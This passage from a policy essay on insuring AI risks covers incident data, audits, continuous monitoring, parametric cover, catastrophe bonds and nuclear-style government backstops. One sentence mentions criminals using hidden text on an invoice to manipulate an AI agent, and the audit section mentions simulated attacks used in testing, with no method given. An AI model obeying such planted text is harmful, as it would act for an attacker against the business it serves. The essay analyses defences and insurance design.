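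The study's most encouraging precedent comes from medicine. American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential malpractice claims, used them to develop safer practices, and cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the project probably does not explain the whole fall, because equipment also improved in those years. Anaesthesia also changed slowly enough for old claims to remain useful, whereas claims about an AI model may arrive after the model has been replaced.

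Voluntary reports can also mislead an insurer about which companies are safer. Suppose a group of careful companies has 100 incidents and reports half of them, while a group of careless companies of the same size has 400 and reports one in ten. The database would show 50 incidents at the careful companies and 40 at the careless ones. Such a database would be much more useful for learning how AI fails than for estimating how often it fails.

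CSIS argues that reports of AI failures are safer to share than reports of cyber incidents, because attackers gain little from knowing that a system invented a medical code. This is true of ordinary errors, but a detailed account of how someone used hidden text on an invoice to manipulate an AI agent could help other criminals do the same.

### Audits, standards and continuous monitoring

Some insurers already test AI systems before covering them. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, builds on NIST's risk framework, the EU's AI Act and a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, according to Fortune (2025). Its testers put a system through thousands of simulated attacks, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Outside evaluators check the system again each quarter. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems.

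Inspection can partly make up for missing claims data. In the 1970s, when few reactors had run for long, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year. A government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* partly credits their on-site inspections. But an inspection of an AI agent can go out of date faster than one of a reactor, which changes little between inspections, because a company can give its agent new powers in an afternoon.

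Schneider and Szpruch want insurers to replace checklists with continuous monitoring. Insurers would grade systems partly by how much they do without human approval and how often their components change, and would review them again after every modification. Premiums could rise with each decision the AI makes and fall for companies with better controls. Model providers could supply much of the data, such as which model version a customer uses, whether its content filters are on and how often its agent makes payments.

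Monitoring would help with moral hazard. In the earlier example, a fully insured accounting firm could save $10,000 a year by no longer checking its AI's work, at an expected cost to its insurer of $15,000. An insurer that monitored the firm monthly could charge $1,250 for each month without checks, more than the roughly $830 the firm would save. However, while an insurer can tell from a log that an employee pressed "approve", it can't tell whether the employee read the tax return. The data may also come from the model provider whose model caused the loss.

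CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts there will give the organisations' findings some weight. A draft bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire one every six months. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the paper.

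The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. CSIS attributes it to Gabriel Weil, who compares such verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a favourable rating. The paper responds that governments would license the verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. But verifiers would still want developers to hire them again. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer loses money if it trusts a lenient audit. That is a stronger safeguard, though insurers competing for customers may relax their demands too.

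Cyber insurance developed without this kind of verification. CSIS cites research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security. Insurers enforced their requirements inconsistently, and by reimbursing ransoms they arguably helped finance the criminals. The paper concludes that AI needs verification from the start. But this history also weakens its claim that hidden information is the most fundamental obstacle, because insurers built a cyber market without solving it. Verification may matter more for making AI safer than for getting insurers to sell cover.

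Others see more success in the record of cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' caution with helping to make multifactor authentication standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points to the gap in results between the best and worst quarter of US cyber insurers, which widened from 53 percentage points of premium in 2019 to 74 in 2020 as ransomware spread. It takes this as evidence that choosing customers carefully and helping them with security reduce claims. But the comparison groups insurers by their results, so luck alone would produce a gap.

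### Paying a fixed sum after a measured event

When the cause of a loss is hard to establish, an insurer can agree to pay a set amount whenever a measured event occurs. This is called parametric or index insurance. Jia and colleagues report that some insurers are trying it for AI failures.

Cloud computing already has such policies. AIG's August 2026 product pays after a two-hour wait, using a formula that combines downtime with its potential financial impact, according to Carrier Management. Howden's *Cloud Outage Insurance* describes cover in which the customer chooses an amount per hour, a waiting period and a maximum, and an independent company detects the outage. Ordinary cyber policies often have waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours, according to Artemis's report on an Amazon cloud outage. That outage lasted almost 15 hours, so a policy with a two-hour wait would have covered about 13 of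 them, compared with about three to seven under an ordinary policy.

Suppose the boiler company from the earlier example buys parametric cover for its AI sales agent. The policy pays $50,000 for each hour of outage after the first two, up to $1 million.

| Event | Real loss | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-hour outage on a quiet Sunday in July | $60,000 | $400,000 |
| A 10-hour outage during a cold snap | $900,000 | $400,000 |
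| A 90-minute outage during a television advertising campaign | $120,000 | $0 |
| A month of wrong price quotes with no outage | $1 million | $0 |

The chance of such a mismatch is called basis risk. A mismatch left people in Malawi short of help during a drought in the 2015–16 growing season. The country's drought insurance relied on a model that greatly underestimated how many people needed food, according to Actuarial Review's *Indexing the Future*. No automatic payment followed, and only a public backlash led to a negotiated one. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives the CrowdStrike outage as a digital example. A policy triggered only by cloud service failures might not have paid out, because the faulty update disabled customers' own devices.

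The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2026) presents parametric cover as a complement to ordinary insurance, with faster payment and a known maximum payout for the insurer. For AI, the main limit on its usefulness is what outsiders can measure. Anyone can detect an outage, but cyber insurers already know how to handle those. Wrong answers are the harder problem, and often only the customer can count them. A customer that reports its own error rate has a reason to exaggerate it once the rate nears the level that triggers a payout.

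For these losses, better records may help more than a fixed payout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers require logs of what an AI system received, produced and did. If a policy excludes faults in the underlying model, the insurer could then run the same prompt on that model alone to see whether it makes the same mistake. Few claims would be large enough to justify this work.

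### Limits, pools and catastrophe bonds

Insurers currently protect themselves against many AI losses occurring at once with exclusions, low policy limits and sublimits (lower caps on one kind of loss within a policy). Customers bear whatever losses these terms leave uncovered.

Leung and colleagues rank six other arrangements by how soon they expect them to form:

1. AI providers promise to pay some of their customers' legal claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do this for some copyright claims.
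2. Companies keep a second AI provider ready. This works only if the backup can really take over.
3. Companies in one industry form an insurer that they own together. It pays their routine losses and buys reinsurance for the largest.
4. Reinsurers create a shared pool for failures at a named AI provider.
5. Investors buy catastrophe bonds, which earn interest but lose some or all of their value after a specified disaster.
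6. The government covers losses above a threshold.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but nobody has issued one for AI because investors and insurers have not agreed on what should trigger a payout. A trigger such as a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may have little to do with how much insurers pay in claims. Even in cyber insurance, these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover. One that the reinsurer Hannover Re renewed for cloud outages was worth $20 million.

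### Terrorism and nuclear schemes

Governments have usually created backstops after private insurers withdrew. After the September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until the US government agreed to share the largest losses (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Britain had set up a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. American insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price the industry could pay until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957.

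| | US terrorism scheme | US nuclear scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Insurers, up to a threshold | Insurers, about $500 million |
| Who pays next | The government | All reactor operators together, about $13 billion |
| Who pays last | – | The government |
| What brings in the government | The Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism | An accident costs more than the first two layers |

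Nuclear schemes in other countries use layers too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention's minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states jointly.

CSIS prefers the nuclear model because the industry pays before taxpayers do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* agrees, calling the terrorism scheme a "straight subsidy" and citing evidence that it has created moral hazard. The report's worst-case scenario, which is not a forecast, is an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage. Under the nuclear model's amounts, insurers and the industry would pay $13.5 billion of that, leaving $86.5 billion for the government.

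In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) applies the nuclear precedent to developers of the most advanced models. Trout, who now works for AIUC, proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, however careful it had been, and the law would cap its liability. Developers would also have to buy insurance.

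Under these rules, victims would not have to prove who was at fault, and insurers would not face claims for the same disaster under many companies' policies. Compulsory insurance would prevent adverse selection, because safe developers could not drop out. Trout expects insurers to pool their money for such large risks, as nuclear insurers do, and so to have less reason to compete by relaxing standards. The nuclear industry also inspects itself through a body whose warnings once led to the removal of a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer.

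The precedent fits some AI risks better than others. CSIS notes that the US has only about 100 commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. Trout's plan partly avoids this problem by applying only to a few developers and the worst disasters, but that leaves fewer companies to share the cost. Split equally, $13 billion comes to about $130 million per reactor, but $2.6 billion each for five AI developers. The plan also wouldn't help the boiler company, because its $1 million loss is too small to count as a catastrophe.

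A backstop can also weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a developer could spend $300 million a year to cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This is worth it for society because it reduces expected losses by $500 million a year. But if the government would pay $90 billion of the damage, the developer's own expected losses would fall by only $50 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to spend the $300 million.

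Without a backstop, the developer might not take the precautions either. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precautions would reduce its expected loss by only $100 million. Trout similarly defends capping liability by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), suggests that the government charge for its protection according to risk. In the example, a fair fee would fall from $900 million to $450 million once the developer took the precautions, which would make them worth taking. But the government would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% one, and nobody has shown how to do that for AI.

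CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but delay it until better loss data exists. The law would have to define which AI failures qualify, or courts could spend years deciding. Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of NotPetya losses ended only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. The paper adds that if AI proves easy to insure, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. This leaves out the developer in the example, who would take less care because of the promise, even if the government never had to pay.

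### Faster adoption or more careful developers

Supporters of these proposals disagree about what AI insurance is for. CSIS expects it to make AI safer, but worries most that a lack of cover will slow adoption in the United States while China moves ahead. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines that make AI a priority for specialised insurance. AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the US economy some $200 billion over a decade, but this number is very rough because AIUC changed one input to an International Monetary Fund estimate without access to the full model.

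Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance so that they invest more in safety. Trout's proposal has a similar purpose. If the law required $10 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $300 million, a developer might have to stop work. People who want faster adoption would call that a failure, but those who want the rule to discipline developers might say it had worked.

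Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will do much to discipline AI companies. They contrast regulation through liability and insurance with a California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. An AIUC employee who replied to them on the website of the Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or merely protect their customers with legal manoeuvres. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that insurers mostly care about harms someone can sue over, so they have little reason to prevent harms that are widely spread or hard to trace.

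The two aims can conflict even when insurance makes each AI system safer. If better controls halved the expected loss per system but cheaper cover tripled the number of systems, total losses would rise by half. Some reforms could also make AI cheaper to insure without making it safer. Ohio's bill on verification organisations would have courts presume that a verified developer is not liable, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as hiding a risk. Developers' premiums would probably fall even if the verifiers missed dangerous faults, because more victims would bear their own losses.
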